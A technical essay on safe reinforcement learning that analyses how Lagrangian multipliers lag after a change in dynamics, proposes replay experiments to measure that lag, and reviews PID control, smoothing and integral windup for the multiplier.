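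The averages appear to pool six algorithms. Two are ordinary Lagrangian methods, PPO-Lagrangian and Tessler and colleagues' reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO). The others are CPO, the projection method CUP, and two versions of Saute, which adds a safety budget to the agent's state. All six did worse under varying physics, including CPO, which has no λ that adapts gradually across updates. Multiplier lag therefore cannot explain all of the extra cost, and the pooled averages cannot show whether the Lagrangian agents were affected more than the others.

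Even separate figures for PPO-Lagrangian wouldn't measure multiplier lag, because the distribution of physics stays the same throughout training and λ has no change to lag behind. The physics varies between episodes, but each update of λ uses an average over many different kinds of physics, and the mixture is much the same from batch to batch. If the agent receives the physical factors as part of its state, the experiment is a single, unchanging CMDP, and its required multiplier, if one exists, applies to the mixture as a whole. The comparison shows that the mixture is harder than the one constant setting. The result would probably differ with another constant setting, since some combinations of friction and mass are easier than others.

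Kwon and colleagues also set the cost limit to zero. Cost cannot be negative, so it never fell below the limit, and λ could only rise or stay constant. These runs therefore could not have produced an oscillating multiplier.

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to control a building's climate and keep the temperature within comfortable bounds. Episodes sometimes begin outside those bounds, so every policy has some expected violation and none can meet a limit of zero. In all ten runs λ climbed to its cap of 100, fifty times the largest fixed weight the paper tried. The Lagrangian agents violated the comfort bounds less than an agent trained at that fixed weight, but they used more energy. A positive limit would have allowed λ to settle.

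Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied a single change in dynamics that occurs after training ends. They trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others, who absorbed and responded to insulin differently. Under PPO-Lagrangian, blood glucose was in the target range 85.29% of the time for the training patients and 75.20% for the new ones. Time in range fell by 8.89 percentage points under RCPO and by 10.55 under CPO.

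None of these policies changed its weights during the test, so the speed of λ did not affect the result. A shield did help. This is a separate program that predicts a patient's glucose and steers the policy away from risky recommendations. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14.15 points. A shield can work on a frozen policy because it alters the actions directly.

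### Choosing the multiplier's learning rate

In their robot experiments, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues also trained RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian with several learning rates for λ. Return and cost varied considerably between rates, and they chose 0.035 for both algorithms as the best compromise. They attribute this sensitivity to the size of the costs, which depends on the task and the physics. Because the cost limit was zero, these runs show how quickly a penalty should grow from the start of training, but not how much further λ would swing above and below its required value at a faster rate.

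With the same rate, PPO-Lagrangian violated the constraint in 13.38% of steps near the end of training in the Point robot's Circle task, compared with 2.47% for RCPO. The exact ratio is unreliable because there were only three seeds and PPO-Lagrangian's standard deviation was 6.74 points. Still, the gap is consistent with the earlier argument that a suitable gain depends on how the policy responds to λ, since the two algorithms update their policies differently.

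An older approach lets the agent itself adjust the multiplier's learning rate. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced MetaL, which computes how a small change in that rate would alter the critic's prediction error and adjusts the rate accordingly. The paper compared MetaL with RC-D4PG, the same agent without the adaptive rate, on simulated cart-pole, walker, quadruped and humanoid tasks.

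MetaL earned a higher average return than RC-D4PG (921 against 648) but also had higher overshoot (0.24 against 0.17). Calian and colleagues define overshoot as the average amount by which an agent still exceeds its limit after it has converged, so these figures do not measure temporary bursts. They also include tasks in which no policy could both succeed and meet the limit. On one such cart-pole task, RC-D4PG gave up most of its reward trying to meet the limit. With fixed multipliers, raising λ from 1 to 100 reduced the average return from 684 to 315, yet overshoot rose slightly, from 0.17 to 0.20.

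Calian and colleagues also logged λ and its learning rate on the cart-pole task. When the limit was achievable, the learning rate rose while violations were large and fell once the agent met the limit. When the limit was unachievable, the learning rate shrank towards zero and λ settled at a compromise value. MetaL's formula adjusts the learning rate in proportion to its current value, so a rate near zero would recover slowly, which could be a problem if the dynamics changed afterwards. Their environments never changed during training, so the experiments did not test this prediction.

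### Changes in the middle of training

Coursey and colleagues changed the dynamics abruptly during learning, but did not plot any method that adapts λ gradually. The closest published experiment with Lagrangian agents seems to be in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026). The agent walks through a small two-dimensional maze to a goal and incurs one unit of cost for each step inside certain cells. During training, Girstl and colleagues changed which cells carried a cost. The agent updates its multiplier by the ordinary rule after every episode, with a cost limit of 5.

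Girstl and colleagues compare two designs. The simpler one, SafeDQN, learns a single prediction of future reward minus λ times future cost. It relearns this prediction slowly after a large change in λ, which adds to the policy lag.

Their main design, SafeDSR, separately learns which situations an action tends to lead to, how much reward each situation brings, and how much cost. It uses λ only when choosing an action, picking the one with the highest predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, so a new λ affects behaviour immediately. When the costly cells move, the agent mainly has to relearn the cost of each situation, which Girstl and colleagues report takes only a few interactions with the environment.

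But moving the costly cells changes the costs, not the dynamics. If the floor became slippery instead, SafeDSR would probably lose much of its advantage, because its predictions of where actions lead would go out of date. Its estimates of the cost of each situation, which it can relearn quickly, would still be correct. Changes in λ would still take effect immediately, but they would be applied to poor predictions.

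*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of λ more cleanly by comparing an adaptive multiplier with a fixed one on the same network weights. However, the weights are frozen during the comparison.

In deep agents, researchers have measured oscillations of λ and cost in unchanging environments, and higher costs when the physics varies or differs from training. The claim that λ would lag after a sudden change in dynamics, with violations continuing until it caught up, is an inference from the update rule, λ's climb at the start of training and Platt's circuits. There seems to be no published experiment that changes a deep Lagrangian agent's dynamics once during learning and records λ and cost before and after. The size of the burst and the multiplier's contribution to it are unknown.

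## Testing whether the multiplier caused the burst

An engineer with a simulator can measure the multiplier's share of a burst by replaying the same shift with different values of λ. The replays take a lot of computing, so it makes sense to check two simpler explanations first. The policy may have stopped learning, or the limit may be impossible to meet under the new dynamics.

### Is the limit still achievable?

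Comparing the policy's action probabilities before and after each update shows whether it is still learning. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If it stays near zero after the shift, the weights are effectively frozen and a different λ would not have changed the robot's behaviour.

Training a copy of the agent on the slippery floor to minimise cost alone can show whether the limit is achievable. If the copy's cost falls to 12, a limit of 25 is achievable. If its cost levels off at 30, the limit is probably out of reach, although one failed training run can't rule out a better policy. A robot that can safely stand still will pass this check easily, even if meeting the limit leaves it with almost no reward.

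The multiplier's curve provides more evidence. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state its own multiplier and shows that it grows without bound in states where no policy can meet the constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) likewise derives an infinite multiplier for an infeasible problem. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the optimal multiplier is finite if at least one policy stays strictly below the constraint limit.

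Such a policy also gives a rough ceiling for λ. Let J* be the highest reward available within the limit. In theory, when λ has its required value, no policy can score more than J* on J − λ(J_C − d). A cautious policy that earns J₀ and costs m units less than the limit scores J₀ + λm, so

λ ≤ (J* − J₀)/m

Suppose a cautious policy on the slippery floor has a cost of 15, 10 under the limit, and earns 12 less reward than the best policy within the limit. Then the required multiplier is at most 1.2. λ may overshoot 1.2 for a while, but if it stays far above that, slow adjustment is not the problem.

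A long rise in λ does not by itself mean that the limit is unachievable. In the one-parameter model with K_I = 0.01, λ climbs for more than 200 updates before it settles. But cost falls during the climb, so after the first few updates, each one raises λ by less. If no policy can get cost below 30, cost levels off there and λ keeps rising by 0.05 per update. In agents that divide the gradient by 1 + λ, cost has 99% of the weight when λ is 99, so a cost still above the limit then is unlikely to respond to a higher λ. Swings in λ do not imply an unachievable limit either, because *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* describes them even in tasks where the agent can eventually meet the limit.

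### What to plot

A useful plot shows cost, λ, the policy change per update and the cost critic's error against environment steps, with the shift marked. Cost is best plotted as the average of each batch, because a running average would blur the jump. The critic's error is the cost it predicts at the start of an episode minus the episode's actual cost, with both discounted the same way.

I suggest reporting episode length as well. In *Learning When to Act*, the final cart-pole agents often ended their episodes early, and the average constraint signal did not show this failure. A robot that tips over after 100 steps would touch fewer hazards, so its lower cost could be mistaken for a recovery.

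Integral control shifts the phase by 90 degrees, so in a steady oscillation cost peaks a quarter of a cycle before λ. The gap is wider in a damped burst. In the model with K_I = 0.1, cost peaks when the dynamics change and λ peaks 24 updates later, about a third of the 73-update cycle.

This pattern confirms that λ is accumulating excess cost, but not that λ caused the burst. λ would trail cost the same way if the excess came from an inaccurate critic or from a policy that had not yet learned to brake earlier. Comparing the values at which λ settles before and after the shift is more informative. If they are about the same, the required multiplier hardly changed, and multiplier lag can explain little of the burst. If λ settles higher after the shift, lag may have contributed, but the curves don't show how much.

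### Replaying the shift

To measure the contribution, save a checkpoint just before the shift. It should include the weights of the policy and critics, λ, the recent episode costs used to update λ, and the running averages inside the optimisers. Adam's first steps after a jump depend on those averages, so resetting them would change the burst. Then apply the same change in physics in three runs, all of which continue to train the policy and critics:

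- **Normal run:** λ updates as usual.
- **Corrected run:** λ jumps to its new required value at the moment of the shift and stays there.
- **Frozen run:** λ stays at its old value.

The test compares each run's gross violation, which is the sum of its positive excess costs, over the same number of updates. Stooke and colleagues also use this sum to compare agents. Multiplier lag accounts for the amount by which the normal run's total exceeds the corrected run's. The violation left in the corrected run comes from policy lag, critic error and the time it takes to collect data on the new floor. The frozen run shows whether λ needed to change at all, since its cost will return to the limit if the policy can recover at the old λ.

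In the one-parameter model, cost jumps by 10 units and the required multiplier rises by 10. The normal run with K_I = 0.01 has a gross violation of 1,000 cost-unit updates. In the corrected run, the excess shrinks by 10% per update, so it totals 10/0.1 = 100. The multiplier therefore accounts for 900 of the 1,000. In the frozen run, the excess never shrinks because the policy is still in balance with the old multiplier.

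| K_I | Normal run | Corrected run | Frozen run, 500 updates | Normal minus corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 136 | 100 | 5,000 | 36 |
| 1 | 71 | 100 | 5,000 | −29 |

The difference is negative at K_I = 1 because λ overshoots its required value and pushes cost down faster than the correct λ would, though a deep dip follows. The corrected run is therefore a reference point and does not give the smallest possible burst. A negative difference means that multiplier lag did no net harm.

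The runs have to be long enough for the normal run to settle. After 100 updates at K_I = 0.01, that run has accumulated only about 671 of its 1,000, so the difference would be 571.

λ should stay fixed in the corrected run. Otherwise it would rise during the remaining burst and go above the value it was supposed to have. At K_I = 0.01, this would reduce the corrected run's gross violation from 100 to about 83, but an equal shortfall below the limit would follow. Stooke and colleagues make a related point, that λ may drift even from a perfect starting value because each update only partly optimises the policy.

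The multiplier has to jump to its corrected value before the first policy update on data from the new floor. In *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent updates its multipliers after its policy, so a new value applies only to data collected afterward. An engineer who set the corrected value at that point would be one batch late.

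### Finding the new required multiplier

The engineer can find the corrected run's λ by sweeping fixed values under the new dynamics, as in a λ-profile. These runs should start from the saved checkpoint, because an agent trained from scratch at a fixed λ may learn a different policy.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran such a sweep on eight tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with values from 0.1 to 10. The best fixed value often missed the limit, in either direction. With a limit of 25, it gave a cost of 25.48 on Goal1, 28.05 on Push1, 14.11 on Button1 and 4.75 on Circle1.

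The spacing may be one reason, since each value was about 21% larger than the one before. In the earlier estimate for the slippery robot, raising λ by one unit lowers the settled cost by 50. Raising λ by 21% from 0.9 would therefore lower the settled cost by more than 9 units, so the engineer would need a second, finer search around the limit.

Small errors in λ can distort the result badly. In the model, if the corrected λ is one unit too low, cost settles one unit above the limit and the corrected run accumulates about 590 instead of 100 over 500 updates. The estimate of multiplier lag is then about 410, when the true figure is 900. If λ is one unit too high, the run accumulates about 76 and the estimate is about 920. It is safer to do the corrected run with values of λ that settle cost on both sides of the limit, and to report both results along with the cost at which each run settled.

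### When the policy causes the burst

Suppose ice makes cost jump by 10 in the model but also lowers the reward for speed, so the required multiplier stays the same. The policy then only needs time to slow down.

The corrected and frozen runs are now identical because the old λ is already correct. Each has a gross violation of 100, and cost approaches the limit without crossing it. In the normal run with K_I = 0.1, λ still accumulates the excess and is about 5.5 units too high by update 12, when cost reaches the limit. Cost then falls to about 3 units below the limit around update 24.

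The extra penalty shortens the burst and reduces gross violation from 100 to about 65. It also makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be for a while, with an equal shortfall of 65 below the limit. On a plot, this looks much like a multiplier that rose too late and then overshot. In the replays, the burst appears in all three runs, but the over-caution appears only in the normal one. The underlying problem here is that the policy adapts slowly, and an engineer who saw only the rise in λ might spend a long time tuning the multiplier instead.

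### Separating policy lag, critic error and measurement delay

A few more runs can separate the causes of the violation that remains in the corrected run. To estimate the effect of critic error, one can hold the policy fixed, collect episodes on the new floor, and retrain the critics until their errors level off, then repeat the corrected run from there. Any reduction in gross violation is due to the better critics.

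Agents that learn from stored experience may have a memory full of data from the dry floor. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that one such agent, SAC-Lagrangian, has biased value estimates, as do other methods of this type. The engineer should therefore refill the memory with data from the new floor when retraining the critics.

If the critics are accurate, most of what remains is policy lag. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows how long this lag can be. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and each region's multiplier acts as a reward for being there. Once the first region's multiplier passes 1 and exceeds the other region's, the best policy is to stay in the first region. In a run of 400,000 updates, the multiplier passed 1 at about update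 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during this delay, and the temporary violation was larger than with a policy that took the multiplier as an input and switched at once.

Measurement delay affects both the policy and λ. The corrected run still has the policy delay, because it must collect a batch on the new floor before the policy can learn from it. But its λ doesn't depend on measured cost, so the comparison counts any delay in the cost signal that feeds the normal run's λ as multiplier lag. Repeating the normal run with λ updated from the latest batch alone would separate out that delay. With the two-update delay from the earlier example at K_I = 0.1, the normal run exceeds the corrected run by 58 units, 22 from the delay and 36 from the gradual accumulation.

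These contributions won't always be additive. Because the policy update multiplies λ by the cost estimate, raising λ also magnifies any error in that estimate. With outdated critics, a run with λ corrected may do badly and make the effect of multiplier lag look small. The same correction with retrained critics might remove most of the burst. If the order of the corrections changes the result, it is better to report both orders than to give each cause a single percentage.

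### When no single multiplier is correct

The replay test assumes that some fixed λ brings the learned policy to the limit, but such a λ may not exist. As λ rises, the robot might switch straight from a shortcut with a cost of 40 to a detour with a cost of 10. It could then average 25 only by alternating between the two routes as λ moves up and down. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that fixed weights can fail in this way. In their two-region task, the agent meets its requirements over time, although none of the policies it uses does so by itself.

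This is a serious objection to the corrected run, because fixing λ stops the alternation that keeps the average at the limit. The engineer could do the run twice, with λ just below and just above the switch, and report the range. Alternatively, the engineer could start λ at its long-run average under the new dynamics and let it update normally. The engineer should then describe the reduction in violation as the effect of raising λ earlier, since there is no required multiplier for λ to lag behind. The comparison should also stop once the normal run settles into a regular cycle, because the alternation adds gross violation indefinitely.

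Even when a fixed λ keeps cost within the limit, it may not give the best policy. On Circle1, the fixed multiplier that Spoor and colleagues selected for a limit of 25 had a return of 45.16 at a cost of 4.75, while PID control reached 46.10 at a cost of 23.37. A corrected run this cautious would remove too much of the violation and so overstate how much of the burst the multiplier caused. Reporting every run's return and settled cost lets readers see when a run is too cautious.

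*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* deals with limits that apply in every state. Each state needs its own multiplier, so a neural network has to approximate them. For an agent trained this way, the corrected run would have to replace the whole multiplier network with one trained under the new dynamics.

### Noise, seeds and the limits of a simulator

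Gross violation is sensitive to noise because it counts only positive errors. Suppose the true cost stays exactly at the limit of 25, but the average of a 20-episode batch has a standard error of 5. The measured gross violation will then grow by about 2 units per update, or 1,000 over 500 updates, which is as large as the whole burst in the worked example. In a simulator, the engineer can reduce this error by evaluating each policy on many extra episodes that the agent doesn't learn from. The engineer can also continue training from the checkpoint without the shift, to measure how much violation the agent's existing oscillations and the remaining noise would have produced anyway.

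One checkpoint is not enough, because if the agent was already oscillating, the burst depends on whether λ was high or low when the floor changed. The engineer should take checkpoints from several independently trained agents and at different points in the cycle, then do all three runs from each. The report should give the difference between the normal and corrected runs for each checkpoint, with an average and a confidence interval.

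Three seeds may be too few to answer the question. For the 13.38% violation rate that Kwon and colleagues reported for PPO-Lagrangian on the Circle task, a standard 95% interval would extend about 17 percentage points either way, which is more than the average itself. With ten seeds and the same spread, it would extend about 5 points either way. When results cluster at two extremes, as they did for the final pendulum agents in *Learning When to Act*, the individual results are more useful than an average.

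The replays also depend on how well the simulator reproduces the shift. Some shifts are hard to simulate. Kwon and colleagues had to leave low damping out of their out-of-distribution tests on the Circle task because it made the simulator unstable. If the simulated ice is less slippery than the real ice, the corrected run will use the wrong λ and the policy will have an easier recovery. On a physical robot, the engineer can't rewind to before the shift, so the logs of cost, λ, policy change and critic error may be the only evidence.

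## Using PID control to make the multiplier respond faster

If the replays show that a slow multiplier caused much of the burst, the obvious remedy is a larger K_I, but in the one-parameter model this also lowers the damping ratio, so cost overshoots and oscillates. Stooke and colleagues proposed PID control to avoid this. Under their rule, a jump in cost immediately raises λ by more than one small step.

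### The update rule, line by line

At each iteration the algorithm receives the average episode cost J_C and computes four quantities:

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

I = max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the excess cost, I is its running sum, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last iteration. K_P and K_D are the proportional and derivative gains. When both are zero, the rule reduces to the ordinary update with a multiplier that starts at zero.

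The robot that had settled at a cost of 25 with λ = 0.5 has a sum I of 50 if K_I = 0.01. We also set K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0.01. The first batch on the slippery floor costs 45, so Δ and ∂ are both 20 and I becomes 70. The new λ is 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.3, where the ordinary rule would give 0.7. If the next batch costs 35, Δ is 10, ∂ is zero and I is 80, so λ drops to 1.0. The ordinary rule would instead raise λ from 0.7 to 0.8, because it increases λ whenever the cost is above the limit.

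Clipping I at zero stops a long safe period from building up a negative sum. Clipping ∂ makes the derivative term resist increases in cost without holding back decreases. The last clip keeps λ non-negative, and it matters even when I is positive, because K_P Δ is negative whenever cost is under the limit. Oddly, the algorithm sets the previous cost to zero at the start, so the first iteration counts the agent's entire cost as a rise.

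The rule calculates λ from scratch at each update, whereas the formula in OmniSafe's documentation adds the three terms to the previous λ. Taken literally, that formula would make K_P an integral gain and K_I a gain on a sum of sums. In the one-parameter model, it would add no damping unless K_D is positive, and with K_D at zero the swings would grow if K_I exceeds K_P/T. Before copying gains from one library to another, it is worth checking which rule the code follows.

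### Where the damping comes from

In the one-parameter model, the ordinary rule is λ' = K_I e. A proportional term adds K_P e to λ, and therefore K_P e' to its rate of change:

λ' = K_I e + K_P e'

Putting this into e'' = cη(−aθ' − cλ') gives

e'' + η(a + c²K_P)e' + ηc²K_I e = 0

The proportional gain K_P adds to the damping, which previously came only from a, the curvature of the reward, and leaves the stiffness unchanged. Cost now returns to the limit without crossing it as long as the integral gain satisfies K_I ≤ (1 + GK_P)²/(4GT), where G is the fall in settled cost per unit of λ and T is the policy's response time. The extra damping could matter a great deal in tasks like those of Spoor and colleagues, where return is nearly linear in cost and the ordinary rule would therefore have almost no damping.

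For a network with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds a matrix to Platt and Barr's damping matrix. The added matrix is the gain times the outer product of the cost gradient with itself. It has no negative eigenvalues, and it damps motion only in directions that change the cost. Platt and Barr's squared penalty has a similar effect, but it also adds a term containing the constraint's second derivatives, and that term can reduce the damping.

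*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) later showed that PI control is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, the standard technique that combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. The equivalence holds when the learner takes one gradient step per multiplier update. Stooke and colleagues' agents passed over each batch eight times per update of λ, so the guarantees don't directly apply to them.

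The derivative term behaves less like drag and more like added mass. If it responded to falls as well as rises, the equation would become

(1 + ηc²K_D)e'' + η(a + c²K_P)e' + ηc²K_I e = 0

Extra mass makes cost rise more slowly, but it also makes cost fall more slowly and lowers the damping ratio. Stooke and colleagues warn that their derivative method may be prone to instability. Making the derivative term respond only to increases in cost avoids part of the problem.

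### The worked example with a proportional term

In the earlier example, a = c = 1 and η = 0.1. When the floor changes, cost jumps to 10 units over the limit and the required multiplier rises by 10. Setting K_P = 1 changes the outcome as follows.

| K_P | K_I | Excess at update 20 | Updates until cost stays within 1 unit | Deepest dip | Net excess | Gross violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
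| 0 | 0.01 | 8.9 | about 216 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | about 314 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | about 47 | about 1.6 | 100 | about 136 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | about 23 | none | 100 | 100 |

With K_I = 0.1, the excess decays as 10e^(−0.1t) and never goes below zero. The proportional term raises λ by 10 at the moment of the jump, which is the full increase needed. As the excess shrinks, the proportional part of λ falls and the integral part grows by the same amount, so λ stays at its new required value. The run follows the same path as the corrected run in the replay test, where an engineer sets λ by hand.

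With K_I = 0.01, the excess halves in about 14 updates instead of 74, but then almost stalls. The proportional term needs an excess of 5 to supply half of the extra λ, and the integral term can replace that contribution only as its sum builds up. Cost therefore takes longer to come within one unit of the limit than it would with no proportional term. Without an integral term, the excess would stay at 5 permanently.

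The net excess is the same in both rows for each K_I. Once the cost has settled at the limit, Δ and the proportional term are both zero, so the integral term must account for the entire change in λ, and the earlier identity for net excess still holds. Proportional control changes when the violation happens and removes the part that overshoot adds, but only a larger K_I reduces the net excess.

Adding proportional control makes a larger K_I usable. With K_P = 5 and K_I = 0.5, the model's excess decays as 10e^(−0.5t) and totals 20, with no dip. Integral control alone could not bring the total below about 64 at any gain. The improvement comes from an initial rise in λ of 50, five times what is needed, which fades as cost falls. Two features of the real algorithm make it doubtful that a deep agent could follow such a spike.

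### Smoothing and rescaling

Batch costs are noisy, and a proportional term passes the noise straight into λ. If a batch average has a standard error of 5 and K_P is 0.1, noise alone moves λ by about 0.5 from one update to the next, which is as large as the robot's dry-floor multiplier. The derivative term is worse because it takes the difference of two noisy numbers and keeps only the positive results, so the errors don't cancel. With the same noise, ∂ averages about 2.8 even when the true cost is constant.

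Stooke and colleagues therefore use exponential moving averages for both terms. At each update, the old average gets a weight of 0.95 for the proportional term and 0.9 for the derivative term, and the new value gets the rest. The derivative term also compares costs 15 iterations apart instead of one. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) takes a similar approach. Its proportional term is based on a smoothed excess, its derivative term on a lagged difference of smoothed costs, and its integral term on the sum of the raw excess.

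With the usual weight of 0.95 on the old average, smoothing removes about 84% of the noise but delays the response to a real jump. A jump of 10 units moves the average by only 0.5 on the first update, and the average takes 14 updates to cover half the jump. In the worked example with K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, this smoothing brings back a dip of about 1.3 units and raises the gross violation from 100 to about 118, which loses half of the proportional term's gain. A weight of 0.5 removes only about 42% of the noise, but the average reflects 94% of a jump within four updates. The weight that works best in steady training may therefore respond too slowly to an abrupt shift.

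The method also divides the policy's gradient by 1 + λ, which gives cost a share u = λ/(1 + λ) of the update and reward the remaining 1 − u. A spike in λ therefore changes the update less when λ is already high. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the cost's share from 33% to 60%, but raising it from 10 to 50 only increases it from 91% to 98%. The latter change cuts the reward's share from 9% to 2%, so the agent almost stops learning its task while λ is high. Stooke and colleagues suggested controlling u directly but left that for later work.

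### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. The method updated λ once per iteration, after collecting 13,312 environment steps, or about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps. The policies were networks with memory, trained by proximal policy optimization. Unconstrained agents exceeded every limit used, so meeting the limits required a change in behavior.

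Under the ordinary update, costs in most of the environments either oscillated or overshot and were slow to settle. In Doggo's button task with K_I = 0.01, costs oscillated at all four limits tried (50, 100, 150 and 200). Adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations and kept the return good.

They then swept K_I over several orders of magnitude in PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1, with limits of 25, 50, 50 and 200 respectively. They tested K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1, with four runs per setting. In DoggoGoal2, the swings under the ordinary update became shorter and smaller as K_I increased, until they disappeared. Proportional control reduced most of the swings to the noise level whenever K_I was above 10⁻⁴.

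When K_I was below 0.1, PI control lowered the gross violation over the whole run in all four tasks. At higher K_I, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. In DoggoGoal2, PI control reached combinations of high final return and low gross violation that integral control alone did not reach at any K_I tested. These results appear as curves averaged over four runs, without a table of effect sizes, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

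In DoggoButton1, the fastest integral control (K_I = 0.1) removed the cost oscillations, but the agent ended with a lower return than one with K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term. Over the first 500 iterations, u jumped between its extremes with the fast integral control and stayed fairly steady with the proportional term. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lost return to this fluctuation. Their explanation fits the rescaled gradient, because reward contributes almost nothing to the update when u is near 1.

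The shrinking swings in the K_I sweep are hard to reconcile with the oscillator model, in which a faster multiplier produces deeper dips after a jump. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, notes the same conflict and conjectures that the disturbance in Stooke and colleagues' runs may come from the agent's own progress at earning reward, which pushes cost up at a fairly constant pace. Raising K_I would move the natural frequency of λ and cost away from that pace, so swings should be largest at some intermediate K_I and smaller on either side. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a sudden change in friction might excite the oscillation at any gain because it contains both fast and slow components.

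Stooke and colleagues kept the physics constant in every experiment. Their results show that PI control damps swings in a stationary task, but its effect on a burst of violations after the dynamics change is still an inference.

### Gradual rises and abrupt jumps

The derivative control experiments come closest to testing a change during training. In DoggoButton1, adding derivative control to integral and PI agents removed their cost overshoot and slowed their approach to the limit. In two other tasks, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit 5 million steps into the run, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. With derivative control, cost rose towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less.

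A higher limit is a much easier change to handle than a slippery floor. The agent is suddenly below its limit, and the cost then rises only as fast as the policy learns to take more risk, which gives a derivative term plenty of time to respond.

Suppose the floor gradually becomes slippery and the robot's cost rises from 15 by 0.5 per update, so that it crosses the limit of 25 after 20 updates. After ten updates, the cost is still 5 below the limit, but it is 5 higher than it was 15 updates earlier. If the derivative term uses that difference, with K_D = 0.1, K_P = 0.02 and the integral sum at zero, λ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the policy starts to slow down well before the first violation.

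An abrupt jump gives no such warning, because cost is flat until the floor changes. The first batch that shows a rise is also the first batch over the limit, so the derivative term reacts at the same time as the proportional term. If the derivative term compares consecutive batches, it drops to zero as soon as cost stops rising. In the worked example, K_D = 1 adds 10 to λ for a single update and lowers cost by one unit. Comparing cost with its value 15 updates earlier makes the boost last longer, so it works like a temporary increase in K_P. Acting earlier would require a signal other than the rise in cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* instead tries to improve the reaction by estimating the disturbance.

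Baelde cautions that the derivative term amplifies any difference between the critic's cost estimate, which trains the policy, and the measured cost, which drives λ. That difference is probably largest just after a dynamics shift.

Baelde also tested a proportional term in an environment that kept changing. The task is very small, with one action per episode. The cost per unit of action rises and falls by 40% in a regular cycle that the agent cannot observe. The multiplier's step size was about 58 times the policy's, whereas the nominal defaults of three widely used libraries make it 117 to 167 times. λ settled into a large oscillation at half the cycle's frequency in 29 of 50 runs with the ordinary update, and in 2 of 50 with K_P = 1.

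Damping does not seem to explain the improvement. Baelde's linear analysis had predicted that at least 6 of 10 PI runs would lock at the most dangerous frequency, and none did. The cycle was already driving λ to zero for part of each period, and Baelde concludes that reaching zero broke up the swing. Return improved only slightly, from 0.227 with the ordinary update at that frequency to 0.232 with PI control, compared with 0.248 without the cycle. The average constraint was satisfied in all these cases, so the experiment is more about oscillation and lost return than about violations.

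### When the accumulated sum becomes too large

Integral windup is the build-up of a controller's summed error while its output can't have any further effect. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) simulates a PI controller left running overnight while the heating is off. The room is cold for eight hours, so the sum keeps growing, and in the morning it holds the valve fully open until the room is more than 6 °C too warm. Either of two standard protections keeps the overshoot below 0.5 °C.

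The clip at zero in Stooke and colleagues' rule prevents only one kind of windup, a negative sum left over from a safe period. It doesn't limit how large the sum can grow during a long violation. Suppose an engineer caps λ at 2, and the floor is so slick for 200 updates that cost stays 10 units over the limit. With K_I = 0.01, the integral term rises by 20 even though λ can't exceed 2. When the grip returns and cost drops to 10 units under the limit, λ stays at its cap for roughly another 200 updates while the sum falls. The ordinary update avoids this problem because it stores the capped λ itself.

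*BCPPO* (2026) fixes the problem by leaving the sum unchanged when the computed λ would be above its cap and the excess is positive, or when λ would be below zero and the excess is negative. The paper proves that the sum can't grow during such a period, but states that this does not establish convergence. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) describes a smoother version for the lower bound, in which the stored value decays towards zero while λ is held at zero. The paper proves that this version converges on convex problems, but does not test it on reinforcement learning.

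Removing the cap doesn't completely remove the windup. Once λ reaches 9, cost already has 90% of the weight in the policy's gradient, and raising λ to 99 only increases that to 99%. With K_I = 0.01, λ then returns from 99 to 9 only after the cost shortfall below the limit, summed over updates, reaches 9,000. Until then, the agent is far more cautious than it needs to be.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replaced the sum with a weighted average. They were worried about a tight limit and an unsafe initial policy, which make the sum grow very fast. Their equation is

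I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1

so old violations gradually lose their weight. They compared three versions of their agent on a Safety Gym task, CarGoal1, with a limit of 25. Proportional control alone gave a poor return, which they attribute to a permanent error at convergence. Ordinary PID control often broke the limit and its return was erratic. The weighted-average version respected the limit with a good return.

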